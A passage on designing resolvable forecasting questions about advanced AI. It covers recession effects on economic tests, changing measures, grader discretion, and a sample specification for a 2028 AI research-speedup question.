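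Recessions mainly affect the economic tests. If GDP fell by 3% in one of the five years to 2030 instead of growing by 2.5%, average growth would be 1.1 points lower. This is more than the 0.8 points that separate the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario from their overall forecast, so one bad year could hide the arrival of very capable AI. A recession could also raise productivity, as it did in 2020. Possible solutions are to compare the peak of one business cycle with the peak of the next, or to write two versions of the question, one of which applies only if there is no recession.

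Measures can also change or stop working before a forecast falls due. The Census Bureau's reworded question on AI adoption and the ceiling of METR's tasks are recent examples. A question should specify the exact version of a measure and a replacement in case it fails. If a statistical agency changes its method, forecasters should convert the old threshold using a period that the agency measured both ways.

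Graders can also limit their own discretion. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. It also specifies in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to defend an early grade out of pride.

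A question about research uplift in 2028 might put these safeguards together as follows:

- **Question:** On average over 2028, did AI make research at any leading AI company at least three times as fast as it would have been without AI?
- **Judge:** An outside evaluator with access to the company's internal data, chosen before 2028, who publishes a central estimate by the end of June 2029.
- **Pauses:** If the company stops training its most capable models for 30 days or more, the measurement period grows by the length of the halt. The evaluator also publishes an estimate for the months before it.
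- **Changed methods:** If the evaluator adopts a new method, it applies both methods to the same six months and adjusts the threshold.
- **Missing evidence:** If the company removes evidence from the report, a second evaluator reads the full version and states whether it supports the estimate.
- **Probabilities:** Both sides publish theirs before 2028 begins, for a result above 3 and for a result below 1.5.

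The last condition is the cheapest to meet and the one that most existing predictions lack.
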